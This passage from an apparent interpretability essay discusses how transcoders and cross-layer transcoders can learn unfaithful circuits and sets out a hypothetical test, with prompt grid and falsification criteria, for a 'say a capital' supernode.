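A transcoder trained on random inputs learned the same mechanism. Olah then made one input, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, account for about 5% of the training data. This time the transcoder learned a special feature that recognizes the whole pattern and produces the right output for it, although the original network treats the three positions independently. The sparsity penalty causes this because it is smaller for one special feature than for three ordinary ones.

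The difference appears when the input changes slightly. Suppose the special feature adds the first three inputs, subtracts 2, and writes the result to all three outputs. For (1, 1, 1), it correctly gives (1, 1, 1). If the first input drops to 0.5, the feature gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), but the original network gives (0.5, 1, 1).

Something similar could happen with text. If a phrase is very common in a transcoder's training data, the transcoder might learn a feature for the whole phrase. This feature would recur on every prompt with that phrase, even if the model itself had no single unit for the phrase.

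Olah largely removed the special feature by also training the transcoder to match the original's Jacobian, which describes how each output responds to a small change in each input, but the remaining features were still slightly distorted. Olah presents the work as very preliminary, and an exact match may not be a suitable goal for a language model in superposition.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can also leave out intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small logical network whose steps are known. If A determines B and B determines C, the CLT may connect A to C directly. The usual sparsity penalties can favor this shortcut over a separate feature for B, because they increase little when an already active feature also writes to later layers. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that cross-layer and per-layer transcoders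 can produce very different circuits for the same behavior in real language models. Intervening on B in the original model would reveal the missing step, because C would change when the graph predicts no change.

A replacement model can closely match the original's outputs and still have these errors. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), which compares circuits in models of four sizes, reports that the smallest replacement model chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time. The paper concludes that transcoder quality cannot explain why one type of circuit was missing from that model. The agreement makes a crude reconstruction failure unlikely, but Olah's transcoder gave the right output for the repeated input while using the wrong mechanism. Training a second transcoder of a different type and repeating the interventions would be a stronger check.

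### A hypothetical test of a "say a capital" supernode

In this hypothetical example, a researcher merges 20 graphs about state capitals and finds a supernode of six late-layer features labeled "say a capital". The claim is that these features cause the model to name a capital whenever the right completion is the capital of any U.S. state.

To separate the task from its wording, the researcher writes many prompts of four kinds:

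| | The answer is a capital | The answer is not a capital |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt contains "capital" | "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" | "The company in Dallas raised its capital from" |
| The prompt does not contain "capital" | "The governor of Texas works in the city of" | "The football team in Dallas is called the" |

If the claim is right, the group should be active on prompts in the left column. If the group only detects the word "capital", it should be active on those in the top row. Before running the new prompts, the researcher also decides which results would count against the claim:

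- The group recurs on new capital prompts no more often than the top 5% of random groups matched for size, layer and frequency. Luck would then be a sufficient explanation.
- The group is as active on the company prompts as on the capital prompts. It probably responds to the word.
- The group is silent on the governor prompts, although the model answers them correctly. At best, it belongs to a mechanism for one kind of wording.
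- Suppressing the group lowers the probability of the right capital no more than suppressing a matched random group does, or it harms unrelated answers just as much. The group would then have no specific role in naming capitals.
- After an interchange with a prompt about the largest city in another state, the answer is usually the other state's largest city. The group would be carrying a particular answer rather than the instruction to name a capital.
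- The effects disappear when the researcher lets attention patterns change, or a second transcoder has no group with similar effects. The supernode may be an artifact of the method.

Some prompts cannot show whether the swap in an interchange test worked. Boston is both the capital and the largest city of Massachusetts, so the predicted answer is the same either way. The researcher should use states whose capital is not their largest city, such as Texas and California.

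The search for bad cases could include cities whose names occur in several states, such as Springfield, and capitals whose names contain the state's name, such as Oklahoma City. With a capital like Oklahoma City, the model might copy the state's name without using the group. Such failures would limit which prompts the claim covers but wouldn't refute it for other prompts.

The existing evidence covers only part of this list. The interventions on ADAG's "capital city first token" cluster, for example, all used one wording. If the hypothetical group worked on that wording and failed on the governor prompts, the researcher could narrow the claim to one template. The researcher would then need to test the narrower claim on new prompts, because it was based on results from the old ones.
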